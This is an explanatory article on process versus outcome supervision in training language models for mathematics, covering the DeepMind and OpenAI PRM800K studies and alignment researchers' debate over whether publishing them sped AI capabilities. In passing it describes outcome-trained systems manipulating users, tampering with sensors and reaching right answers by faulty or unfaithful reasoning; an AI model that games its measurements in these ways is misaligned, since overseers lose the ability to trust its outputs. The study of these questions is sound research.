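# Did publishing process supervision results speed up AI reasoning more than AI oversight? The alignment researchers' debate

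## Step-by-step feedback and the question of its side effects

Process supervision trains an AI model by giving feedback on each step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. The distinction matters for language models because they do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person can then grade the steps as well as the answer.

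*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods at the AI laboratory DeepMind, using school arithmetic. In May 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison at OpenAI on harder mathematics. The team also released PRM800K, a dataset of the roughly 800,000 human step labels it had collected. In the accompanying announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI said that process supervision carried a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether work like this mainly helps people oversee AI or mainly makes AI more capable, and about whether anyone should publish it.

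### A right answer by a wrong step

Maxwell (1959), in *Fallacies in Mathematics*, used the word "howler" for "an error which leads innocently to a correct result". One of the howlers he collected concerns the equation (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4. A pupil half remembers a rule about factors and sets each one equal to 4. Here is how the two kinds of supervision would grade the solution:

| Step | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
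|---|---|---|
| The two factors multiply to 4. | Correct | Correct |
| So x + 3 = 4 or 2 − x = 4. | Correct | Incorrect |
| So x = 1 or x = −2. | Correct | Incorrect, because it rests on the step before |

The rule works only for zero. If two numbers multiply to 0, one of them must be 0, but two numbers can multiply to 4 without either being 4. A correct solution multiplies out the brackets to get x² + x − 2 = 0, then factors that into (x + 2)(x − 1) = 0, so x = 1 or x = −2, the same answers the pupil got. A grader who checks only the answers against a key would give full credit to every line of the pupil's solution, including the second, which a grader who reads each line would mark wrong.

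The false step does not always give the right roots. OpenStax's *Analyzing Errors When Solving Quadratic Equations* includes (x − 5)(x + 1) = 7, where the same step gives 12 and 6 instead of 6 and −2. Checking against an answer key catches that mistake. But Maxwell also shows that a quadratic equation can be rearranged so that the false step gives both roots. A model trained only on equations in that form could learn the false step and score perfectly, and its trainers would see no sign of the error until it tried an equation in another form. Lightman and colleagues use the term "false positives" for solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

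Outcome supervision also doesn't identify where a solution went wrong. If a long solution fails near the end, checking it against the answer key shows only that it contains a mistake, and the training process has to locate the mistake using many other examples. A step label marks the faulty step. Step labels take more human labour, though, because a computer can compare a final answer with a key, whereas Lightman and colleagues had to pay people to read the steps.

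### How the labels reach a model

People cannot read every solution a model produces, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the grade. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives compact definitions. An outcome reward model (ORM) takes a question q and a whole solution x, and outputs one probability that the final answer is correct:

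p = ORM(q, x)

A process reward model (PRM) takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and outputs a probability that this next step is correct:

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

Lightman and colleagues compare whole solutions by multiplying each one's step probabilities. If a PRM gives the three lines of the howler 0.98, 0.04 and 0.90, the product is about 0.035, so the solution ranks near the bottom. An ORM that predicted its target perfectly would give the same solution a score of 1.

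Developers can use these scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, they sample N solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest score, leaving the model that wrote them unchanged. In reinforcement learning, they train that model to produce high-scoring outputs more often, so it can learn from the reward model's incorrect scores as well as its correct ones. Uesato and colleagues tried both. Lightman and colleagues used only best-of-N selection and deliberately left reinforcement learning of the solution-writing model for later work, so their experiment tested how well a reward model selects solutions but not how training against step scores affects a model's reasoning.

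### The other meaning of "process-based"

Participants in the debate have often confused grading written steps with myopic training. In myopic training, an overseer judges each action an AI system proposes before anyone carries it out, and the system is never rewarded for how the action turns out. For example, if a system proposed an email to a customer, outcome-based training would reward it for a rise in sales, while myopic training would reward it if a manager who read the draft thought sending it was a good idea, regardless of later sales.

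Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, describes a form of process supervision that does not require readable reasoning. He learned it from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A system could brainstorm for five hours in a way that no human can follow, leaving no steps for a person to label, and still qualify as long as it had no contact with the outside world in that time and an overseer judged the proposal at the end.

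A developer can also generate step labels automatically by checking which steps tend to lead to right answers. This is still process supervision in the sense that steps are labelled, but it makes the reward depend on outcomes again. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on myopic training, uses rewards for individual steps and, for this reason, rules out basing them on outcomes.

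Some of the confusion goes back to *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), an essay written for the research organisation Ought that both camps cite. It describes a spectrum between process-based and outcome-based systems. Its definition requires "direct supervision of reasoning steps", which sounds like step labels, but its example of a business adviser that learns from actions that look good in foresight sounds like myopic training. Byrnes reports that he needed many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread to find out which idea Karnofsky meant.

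Confusing the two methods matters most when people discuss their effect on performance. Farquhar and colleagues expect their method, myopic training, to earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition", because it gives up strategies whose value the overseer cannot see. OpenAI's claim of a negative alignment tax was about step labels in mathematics, so it gives no reason to think that myopic training would avoid this loss.

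### What a negative tax measures

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. For performance, the definition is a subtraction:

alignment tax = performance of the best less safe method − performance of the safer method, at equal cost

If the best less safe method solves 70 problems out of 100 and the safer one solves 66, the tax is 4 points. If the safer one solves 74, the tax is −4, and a developer who cares only about performance should switch. (These figures are invented.)

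The tax is measured against the best less safe method at equal cost. If the safer method scores 74 and two less safe methods score 70 and 80, the tax is 6 points. A negative tax can also turn positive when somebody improves a less safe method, even if the safer one stays the same.

The full alignment tax is harder to estimate. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the 2023 OpenAI paper, separates lost performance from the expense of development and from delay before release. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the safer model must always write two answers and keep the better one to catch up, the tax is 100%. Under this scheme, a method could have a negative performance tax and a large development tax. Step labels may be an example, since people have to write them, while an answer key is nearly free.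 Lightman and colleagues partly answer this concern by arguing that, where no key exists, a grader can establish that a solution is correct only by looking for its first mistake, so labelling the outcome takes about as much work as labelling the process.

Alignment researchers care about the tax because of competition. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with it: get companies and governments to accept the tax, or reduce it. A negative tax would be better than either, because nobody would need persuading to use the safer method. OpenAI hoped for this effect when it said its result could increase adoption of process supervision.

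Under this formula, a safer method that beats the best less safe one at the same cost also raises the best available performance. The 4 points that give a careless developer a reason to adopt the method also give that developer a more capable model. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much safety the method adds, which the formula does not measure.

### Acceleration that would not have happened anyway

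When safety research speeds up general AI progress, the side effect is usually called a capabilities externality. Economists use "externality" for an effect on people outside a transaction. *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of researchers who stumble on a more efficient training technique while working on alignment. People who fear advanced AI count the speed-up as a harm because it leaves less time to learn how to control such systems.

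The only speed-up that counts against a publication is counterfactual acceleration, meaning how much earlier a capability arrived than it would have without the publication. Suppose a laboratory publishes a training trick in May that a competitor would have found on its own in September. The competitor gets the trick four months early, but if its next model has to wait for a data centre that opens the following spring, the model may come out on the same day regardless, in which case the acceleration is zero. For a smaller company that would never have found the trick, the acceleration could be years, though it may have little influence on when the most capable systems arrive.

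A citation is evidence that a later system used a published idea, but neither the citation nor the use shows what the engineers would have done without the paper. The benefits should be judged the same way. If other researchers would soon have produced an equally good oversight method, the publication deserves credit only for the time it saved.

These estimates stay rough because nobody can observe what would have happened without the publication. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, another forum post, treats the choice to publish as a ratio of the good done by speeding up alignment to the harm done by speeding up capabilities, but says that hard numbers are "essentially impossible to conjure". Rough estimates can still distinguish a delay of weeks from one of years.

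### Doing the research, publishing it, releasing the data

People who argue about "the publication" often run together three decisions that could have gone different ways.

OpenAI had to decide whether to do the research or have the same people work on something else. Even if the company had kept the results secret, they could have sped up the development of its own models and also taught it something about supervising them.

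Publishing the finding was a separate choice. A competitor that reads that step labels work on hard mathematics can invest in them with less fear of wasting money, even if it has to collect every label itself. Outside safety researchers get the same information and can check the claim and find its limits.

Releasing PRM800K went a step further than publishing the paper. A rich laboratory could have paid for its own labels once it knew they were useful, so the data probably mattered most to those who could not, such as academics, small companies and independent safety researchers. Lightman and colleagues said they hoped that removing this "significant barrier to entry" would encourage alignment research, but the release made the data available to everyone, whatever their purpose. Someone could reasonably approve of the research and the paper but think OpenAI should have kept the labels private,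 or think that releasing them did little harm once the paper was out.

There is little written debate about the 2023 paper itself. Most of the relevant arguments come from two older and larger disputes. One is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that helped turn raw text predictors into assistants such as ChatGPT. The other is about whether people worried about AI should share what they know about its capabilities. Many of those arguments do not mention process supervision, so applying them to step labels requires a further inference that may not hold.

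## The arguments already in place, 2022 to early 2023

### Ought's case for supervising process

Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* in April 2022, more than a year before OpenAI's paper. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote that the essay contained almost no new ideas, and gave most of the credit for any new ones to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Uesato was the first author of the DeepMind comparison that November.

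Stuhlmüller and Byun also worried that, under outcome supervision, AI would learn to hold people's attention, persuade them in short conversations and design toxic molecules well before it could help with long-range forecasting, government policy or alignment research. Outcome supervision needs data on results, and some results arrive much sooner than others. A company can see within minutes whether a video kept someone watching, but nobody can wait thirty years to train a model on whether a policy worked. Stuhlmüller and Byun said process supervision had better "differential capabilities" because it could train AI for tasks that have no outcome data.

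The method splits a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, and people demonstrate or grade each one. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system could list the relevant studies, check which were randomised trials on similar people, and combine the results of those trials. A person can check each step without finding out whether the supplements worked.

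Ought wanted process supervision to make AI more capable at tasks Ought considered neglected. On this view, a gain in capabilities does harm only if it spreads to other tasks or brings dangerous systems closer. School mathematics is an odd test of the idea because its problems have an answer key, and Ought's argument was about tasks that have none.

The rest of the case was about safety. Outcome-based training rewards a system for raising a measurement, and a capable enough system might raise it by tampering with sensors or corrupting the institutions that do the measuring. If people understood each component's role and trained it only for that role, the system would have less opportunity to cheat.

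Stuhlmüller and Byun called both approaches "attractors", meaning that developers who had built around either one would find it hard to leave. Suppose a question-answering system has one component that writes search queries, another that extracts passages and a third that summarises them. An engineer who adjusts all three together to raise users' ratings will usually succeed, but the first component may end up writing queries that make sense only to the second, and then nobody can check it separately. A process-based system might prevent this if it included an evaluator that rejected any change that blurred the components' roles. Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that the pull towards process-based systems was the weaker one, and that end-to-end systems had already won in computer vision and language processing.

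That history gave them a reason to hurry. If early advanced systems caused trouble, developers would want to switch to process supervision, but could do so only if it was already good enough. They also thought, before anybody had impressive results, that publicising such results might change research tastes at laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI, which had better infrastructure for training on outcomes.

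In the comments, Ivan Vendrov asked why anyone would install such an evaluator, since the people running a real system would face strong pressure to optimise all of it for results. He thought process-based systems had a better chance of winning on cost. A maker of robotic arms, for example, might combine a general vision network with a general action network, because many customers can share the expense of training each one. David Schneider-Joseph replied that a system tuned only for results might misbehave in conditions unlike its training, and that its owners would want to avoid this for their own sake (*All of Ivan Vendrov's Comments + Replies*).

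Vendrov also doubted the safety claim. He thought he could predict a system's failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code, if he knew which outcome the system had learned to pursue and in what environment. He found it plausible that people should use their limited supervision to specify the outcome better. His comparison fits Ought's modular systems better than step labels, since a person grading a line of algebra needs to follow only the lines above it. The commercial pressure he described applies to both, because a developer who can check final answers by computer always has a cheap alternative to grading steps.

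In the same thread, a newcomer asked what Ought made of Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that people should stop publishing all capabilities research. Someone answered that that view was too absolute, but that capabilities research should be considered harmful unless there were good reasons for it.

### DeepMind's comparison on school mathematics

For their comparison, Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, with 1,319 problems set aside for testing, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured two kinds of error:

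final-answer error = problems with a wrong answer ÷ all problems

reasoning error = problems with a right answer but at least one wrong step ÷ problems with a right answer

For reasoning error, which the paper calls "trace error", people read the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

In this study, "process-based" covered more than step labels. For the simplest process-based method, the team trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people. For the most outcome-based method, they gave the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the cycle. They also trained ORMs on final answers and a PRM on 9,856 step labels, about an eightieth of the number OpenAI later released.

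At test time the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model decided among them.

| How the model learned | What chose the solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| By imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From its own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
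| By imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| By imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, the process-based model solved 77.7% of the problems and the outcome-based model 76.5%, so the alignment tax was −1.2 percentage points. After reinforcement learning, the version using an outcome-supervised reward model scored 0.2 points higher than the version using a process-supervised one. With 1,319 test problems, chance alone could shift each score by about a point, so the alignment tax on performance was close to zero. Imitation did require people to write more. Each human solution supplied hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while a bare answer supplied between one and four.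 A developer who cared only about right answers had little reason to pay for full solutions.

The clear gain from process-based training was in the reasoning. With a majority vote, reasoning error was 19.8% for the outcome-trained model and 11.4% for the process-based one, and the gap was proportionally larger when reward models chose the solutions. One outcome-trained solution correctly found that a man who uses 6 face masks a day uses 12 every two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day". The percentages are rough because raters disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if only mistakes marked by both raters count, and 31.7% if mistakes marked by either rater count. The process-based model had lower error by both measures, at 4.8% and 18.0%.

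Better reasoning may also have made the system's confidence more informative. When the researchers let it decline the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, the imitation model's final-answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, compared with about threefold for the model trained on right answers.

This looks like the result Ought had hoped for, with about the same performance and reasoning that a person can check more easily. But most of the improvement in reasoning did not depend on step labels. An ORM trained without them, choosing among the imitation model's solutions, brought reasoning error down to 4.4%, close to the PRM's 3.5%. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can learn to recognise a sound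 step more easily than it can compute the answer internally and compare. When they started from the five worked examples and used an ORM to guide reinforcement learning, reasoning error was 5.5%, against 12.4% for training directly on right answers. In this setting, answer keys could supply much of the improvement in reasoning if they were first used to train a reward model.

Uesato and colleagues warned against expecting the same result outside mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so grading answers indirectly grades steps. If a model were instead trained to satisfy users, it might score better by manipulating them, and outcome supervision would reward the manipulation. The study may therefore understate what process supervision adds in the settings that worried Ought. But it did not support Schneider-Joseph's point about unfamiliar conditions. On pre-algebra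 problems from another collection, every model got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision. The team also cautioned that a written solution need not reflect the computation inside the model, so a low reasoning error shows that the text is sound but not how the model reached its answer.

The study also advanced capabilities, cutting the best published final-answer error on GSM8K from 16.8% to 12.7%. But a version that never used the human solutions or step labels reached 13.8%, so about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on process supervision.

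### The dispute over human-feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also relies on a reward model, but people judge whole responses instead of steps. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He wrote this in January, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

He presumed that safety researchers contribute little to the overall pace of AI, because there are few of them, they are not trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less in a crowded field. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this presumption. He also thought that the more commercially valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it anyway.

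Christiano feared that the field would cripple itself if it avoided every useful problem. Researchers who have never built a basic method cannot watch it fail, will struggle to persuade others that its failures matter, and get no practice at turning theory into working systems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, rely on the same methods for learning from expensive human judgements. He also did not think that holding back useful methods would delay AI progress much, since people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest more abruptly once they realised what it could do.

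The argument about practice applies well to step labels, because nobody can learn how a PRM fails without training one. The presumption about scale is harder to apply, because it depends on how close other laboratories were to the same result, which could differ greatly between RLHF and process supervision.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had just shown how much RLHF mattered commercially. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a 2020 model that had attracted far less attention. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. Among laboratories focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had set up its own version of RLHF, and many of Anthropic's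 staff came from OpenAI. Habryka also recalled that people working on RLHF used to say the work would probably not happen without them, and if they were right, they could not later excuse its side effects as inevitable.

Christiano answered that he had never expected the world to go without RLHF. He attributed ChatGPT's impact mainly to its chat interface, easy public access and a better underlying model, and thought that ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. He expected that the public would have discovered how good language models had become anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

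Much of the disagreement disappeared when Habryka and Christiano compared definitions. Habryka was counting total AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano estimated that cancelling the ChatGPT release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the $10 billion to go more directly into building highly capable systems. He also worried about how many companies were joining the race. Both estimates cover the whole release, of which RLHF was one part. In a footnote he added much later, Christiano made a "wild guess" that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

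Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically after its launch in February 2023, seemed to offer a test of whether RLHF was necessary. Habryka relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives to RLHF could not produce a viable product. Others blamed careless training and pointed out that earlier models without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way Bing did. The episode did not settle much, because the participants were guessing at how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

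By Habryka's own account, RLHF sped up AI through ChatGPT, which attracted an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. DeepMind's models gave about as many right answers with process supervision as without it, so that study gave no evidence of a similar commercial effect. His objection would be stronger if grading individual steps made AI reasoning substantially more useful, and OpenAI's result on harder mathematics raised that possibility a few months later.

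Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF was neutral at best if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they would not have, because of its effect on capabilities. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters in most of science and engineering, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

He was right that the dilemma leaves out the most likely case, in which the work makes a method available some months earlier. Safety and capabilities researchers may not benefit equally from those months. A safety team might start on the next problem immediately, or a company might immediately put the method into a product while the follow-up safety work never gets done.

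### When helping alignment more is not enough

Weighing gains in AI reasoning against gains in oversight is a version of an older idea, differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and defines it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer. Alignment researchers often used this idea to defend their own projects, arguing that the work advanced capabilities but advanced alignment more, so it was good on balance.

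Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected that defence in 2022. He distinguished parallel research, which many people can do at the same time, from serial research, in which each stage has to wait for the one before. In his toy example, solving alignment takes 900 researcher-years of parallel work and 25 years of serial work, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 26 years away. A project that completes all the parallel work but brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years for the serial work. Alignment then fails, even though the project did far more for alignment than for capabilities by ordinary measures.

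Soares thought that work close to observing how current systems behave was easier to divide among researchers, while work that needed new concepts was more serial. He compared the latter to general relativity, which he doubted anyone could have reached without one researcher spending years rethinking the basics. By his rule of thumb, labelling steps and comparing reward models would mostly be work that could be divided, so he would presumably have set a high bar for spending time on it.

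Soares was more accepting of some unusual theoretical alignment work that might speed up AI, as long as researchers avoided publishing large advances that were likely to bring AGI closer. (Christiano would argue for more openness about AI capabilities in July 2023.) Soares also accepted that mainstream research is less likely to have a large counterfactual effect, because someone else often has the same idea a few months or years later. His view of the size of the effect was therefore fairly close to Christiano's, and they differed mainly in how much they would give up to avoid losing a few months.

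One commenter objected to this whole style of reasoning. They argued that most of a project's possible benefits to alignment have not happened yet, so a researcher can make the comparison come out either way and will be tempted to conclude that their own work is good.

Vendrov agreed that the bar for using up serial time should be very high, but argued that people might need results from shareable research to learn which serial research was worth doing. He also noted that the examples of serial work all came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up when more people join, as in wartime. Rob Bensinger answered that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew even in principle what solving it would involve.

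DeepMind's experiment gives Vendrov's argument some support. The researchers had to run the comparison to discover, to their surprise, that a reward model trained only on final answers had learned to grade steps, which bears on whether human step labels are worth collecting at all. Whether such findings are worth the lost time depends on how much they redirect later research, and in early 2023 it was too soon to know.

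## The May 2023 paper: what OpenAI measured, claimed and released

DeepMind's researchers had found that step labels barely changed how many school arithmetic problems a model got right. Lightman and colleagues got a different result from a larger version of the comparison, which used GPT-4, far more step labels, and MATH, a harder collection of 12,500 problems covering high-school courses and competitions. Lightman described how hard these problems had been for AI in a July 2023 talk to the OpenAI Forum, the company's community for outside experts. When MATH came out in 2021, the best method solved 6.9% of the test problems, and the record before GPT-4 was 50.3%.

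### How the team made PRM800K

The team began with a version of GPT-4 trained only to predict text, without RLHF, and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical writing. To get it to write one step per line, they showed it a few examples, had it attempt MATH problems, and trained it on the solutions that reached the right final answer. They meant this to teach the format, not new skills. It was the only time the solution-writing model learned from its own attempts.

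Human labellers then rated each step of the model's solutions as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step was correct and easy to verify, and it moved the solution forward. A neutral step was acceptable but made no progress, and anything else was negative. The labellers could see the right final answer but no worked solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one method. Lightman said in his talk that finding qualified people took a lot of trial and error. The team ended up with mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted something like a teaching assistant's job for slightly better pay. Candidates had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 trial questions, and the team kept checking the labellers' work afterwards.

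In one solution in the dataset, the model tried to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The labeller rated the first two lines neutral, since they only restated the problem and suggested factoring both numbers. In the third line, the model wrote that 200,000 equals 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000. The labeller marked that line negative and did not grade the 13 lines after it. In those lines, the model concluded that the greatest common factor was 320,000, which is larger than 200,000 and so cannot be a factor of it. The whole labelling task took more than four and a half minutes.

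Labelling steps only up to the first mistake saved labour. It also simplified the comparison with outcome supervision, because the step labels added only the location of that mistake.

In an early phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, people rated several possible next steps at each point in a solution and could write their own if all of them were bad. Many of these solutions contained reasonable steps but made no progress, so the team switched to grading complete solutions. It collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions in total. After removing quality checks and unfinished tasks, it had the roughly 800,000 labels that give PRM800K its name, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To have that many problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept a random 500 for testing.

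### Which mistakes to pay for

Labelling obvious errors does little to improve a reward model, so the team used active learning to select solutions with errors that its current PRM had missed. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote many solutions to each problem, the PRM scored them, and labellers received the highest-scoring solutions with wrong final answers. A wrong answer meant that the PRM had overlooked at least one bad step. The team then retrained the PRM on the new labels before the next round.

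About 73% of the labelled steps in PRM800K are correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions end in the right answer. So at most one solution in seven could be a howler of the kind Maxwell collected, which reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. A process reward model (PRM) trained on this data has to learn to catch howlers mainly from similar bad steps in solutions with wrong answers.

In a separate test with smaller models, Lightman and colleagues estimated that active learning made each label worth about 2.6 randomly chosen ones. They also tried repeated retraining in this test, but training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better.

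### Results on the 500 test problems

For each of the 500 test problems, the solution-writing model produced 1,860 attempts, and the team compared three ways of choosing among them. The PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of the problems, the ORM's on 72.4%, and the most common answer on 69.6%. Chance could shift each score by about two points, but the PRM scored higher than the ORM for every number of attempts and at every level of difficulty.

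Multiplying the step probabilities slightly penalises longer solutions. If every step gets 0.98, a solution with ten steps scores 0.82 and one with thirty scores 0.55. The choice of scoring method made little difference. The PRM still solved between 77.4% and 77.8% of problems when the team used the lowest step score instead of the product, or counted neutral steps as bad.

The PRM's lead grew with the number of attempts. Extra attempts give a reward model more chances to find a rare correct solution, but also more chances to give a convincing wrong one the top score. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse with more attempts, while the PRM did not. In an example that Lightman and colleagues picked to show the PRM at its best, the solution-writing model solved a trigonometry problem about once in a thousand attempts, so only about two of the 1,860 solutions would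 have been correct. The PRM gave the top score to a correct one, which a majority vote would almost certainly have missed.

Much of this skill seems to have been careful checking of routine work. Asked whether a calculator would help, Lightman said that on a hard trigonometry problem the model might make an algebra mistake in 99 attempts and get through the algebra in one, and that the PRM could reject the 99. In that sense the PRM was already acting as a calculator. The PRM was weaker on some counting arguments. In one problem it accepted that there were five ways to hand back a ball of the same colour because there were five colours, although the player had two balls of that colour to choose from each time.

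### A fairer comparison with smaller models

The 5.8-point gap between the ORM and the PRM does not isolate the effect of step labels, because the team trained the two models on different solutions while trying to build the strongest version of each. It trained the ORM on 100 random attempts at each problem, about ten times as many solutions as it used for the PRM. The PRM's training data consisted mostly of wrong solutions that looked convincing.

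To compare the labels directly, the team used models that had taken about 200 times less computing power to pretrain. The large PRM stood in for human labellers, because paying people to repeat the work would have cost too much. Each small reward model learned from the same solutions with one of three kinds of label:

- the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake
- a single verdict on the whole solution, which passed only if the large PRM accepted every step
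- a single verdict from checking the final answer

The step verdicts produced the best selector at every amount of data, and checking final answers produced the worst. The middle method helps explain why. It gives one label per solution, as checking final answers does, but it can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. Its advantage over checking final answers therefore comes from removing these false positives, and the step verdicts' further advantage comes from showing where each mistake is. Lightman and colleagues thought the middle method was the more relevant form of outcome supervision, since MATH may have unusually many false positives, but invited readers to decide for themselves.

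Lightman suggested in his talk that the second part of the gap "maybe could be closed with a lot more data". If so, step labels are better partly because they require less data, and their advantage could shrink for a developer with answer keys and plenty of computing power. The same reasoning could also reconcile the result with DeepMind's. In the small-scale test, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and process supervision outperformed outcome supervision as the number of labelled solutions grew.

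### Exams newer than the training data

Some MATH problems appear on websites, so GPT-4 may have seen them during training. Lightman and colleagues expected any leak to help all three selection methods equally, but they also tested the methods on exams published after OpenAI had assembled the training data. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school students take after college-level courses, and two mathematics competitions, AMC10 and AMC12. Each method chose among 100 attempts.

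| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process reward model scored highest on all three AP exams and on the competitions, even though its step labels covered only mathematics and two of the AP exams were in physics and chemistry. It beat majority voting by only two to five questions on each AP exam, but by about 17 on the competitions. The outcome reward model did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so using a reward model trained on outcomes could lower accuracy on new kinds of questions.

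These exams still have answer keys, so the experiment did not test the kinds of task Ought had in mind. When someone at the talk asked about mathematical proofs, Lightman said the method suited them because a person can check each step without a final answer. The difficulty would be finding and paying people who could grade problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Claims about alignment

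In its announcement, OpenAI said it had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", and that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce a chain of thought that people endorse. Those statements describe what could happen if a developer used a PRM in reinforcement learning. In this experiment, the solution-writing model never received a reward for a step. Lightman told the Forum that the team had used the labels only to train reward models, and he called it an open question how to use them to train a model to write better solutions.

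Selection could still have improved the reasoning that a user sees, since the PRM prefers solutions whose steps look sound. But the team scored the chosen solutions only by their final answers and reported no equivalent of the reasoning error that Uesato and colleagues measured. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the PRM's 391 right answers were reached through faulty reasoning, or whether the ORM's 362 included more such answers. The team also did not test whether the written steps reflected how the model had reached its answers.

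The paper's most relevant evidence on safety came from the easy problems where extra attempts fooled the ORM but not the PRM. This was encouraging, but the solution-writing model was not being trained on the PRM's scores, so it could not learn to write wrong solutions that the PRM would accept. The rest of the safety case was an argument, citing Ought and others, that people can interpret step-by-step reasoning more easily and that rewarding it directly avoids relying on outcomes as a proxy for good behaviour.

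Later researchers found that a PRM's ability to select right answers is also a poor guide to how well it checks steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained a PRM on PRM800K for *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. When it chose among eight solutions, it averaged 64.9% across seven sets of problems, slightly below the 66.2% a majority vote achieved. But at locating the first mistake in a solution, it scored 56.5 out of 100, while PRMs trained on step labels the team generated automatically from final answers scored 40.2. *SAPO* (2026), a paper on small reasoning models, likewise warns against judging PRMs only by final answers.

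Best-of-N selection can lower a PRM's score even when the PRM judges the reasoning correctly. If it rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through a glaring error, and picks a more carefully reasoned one that ends in the wrong answer, it loses a point. Zhang and colleagues used smaller models and far fewer attempts than OpenAI, so their experiment does not overturn the 2023 result. But it suggests that OpenAI's measure, which did not test how useful the labels were for oversight, could also have understated that usefulness.

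On performance, the claim of a negative alignment tax holds for this test. With the same solution-writing model and the same number of attempts, the ORM's score minus the PRM's is 72.4 − 78.2 = −5.8 points. That figure leaves out the cost of about a million human labels. Calling it an alignment tax also assumes that the PRM was the safer of the two, which the team had argued but not measured. The data support the claim that a PRM trained on enough step labels is better at selecting correct answers in mathematics and some neighbouring sciences.

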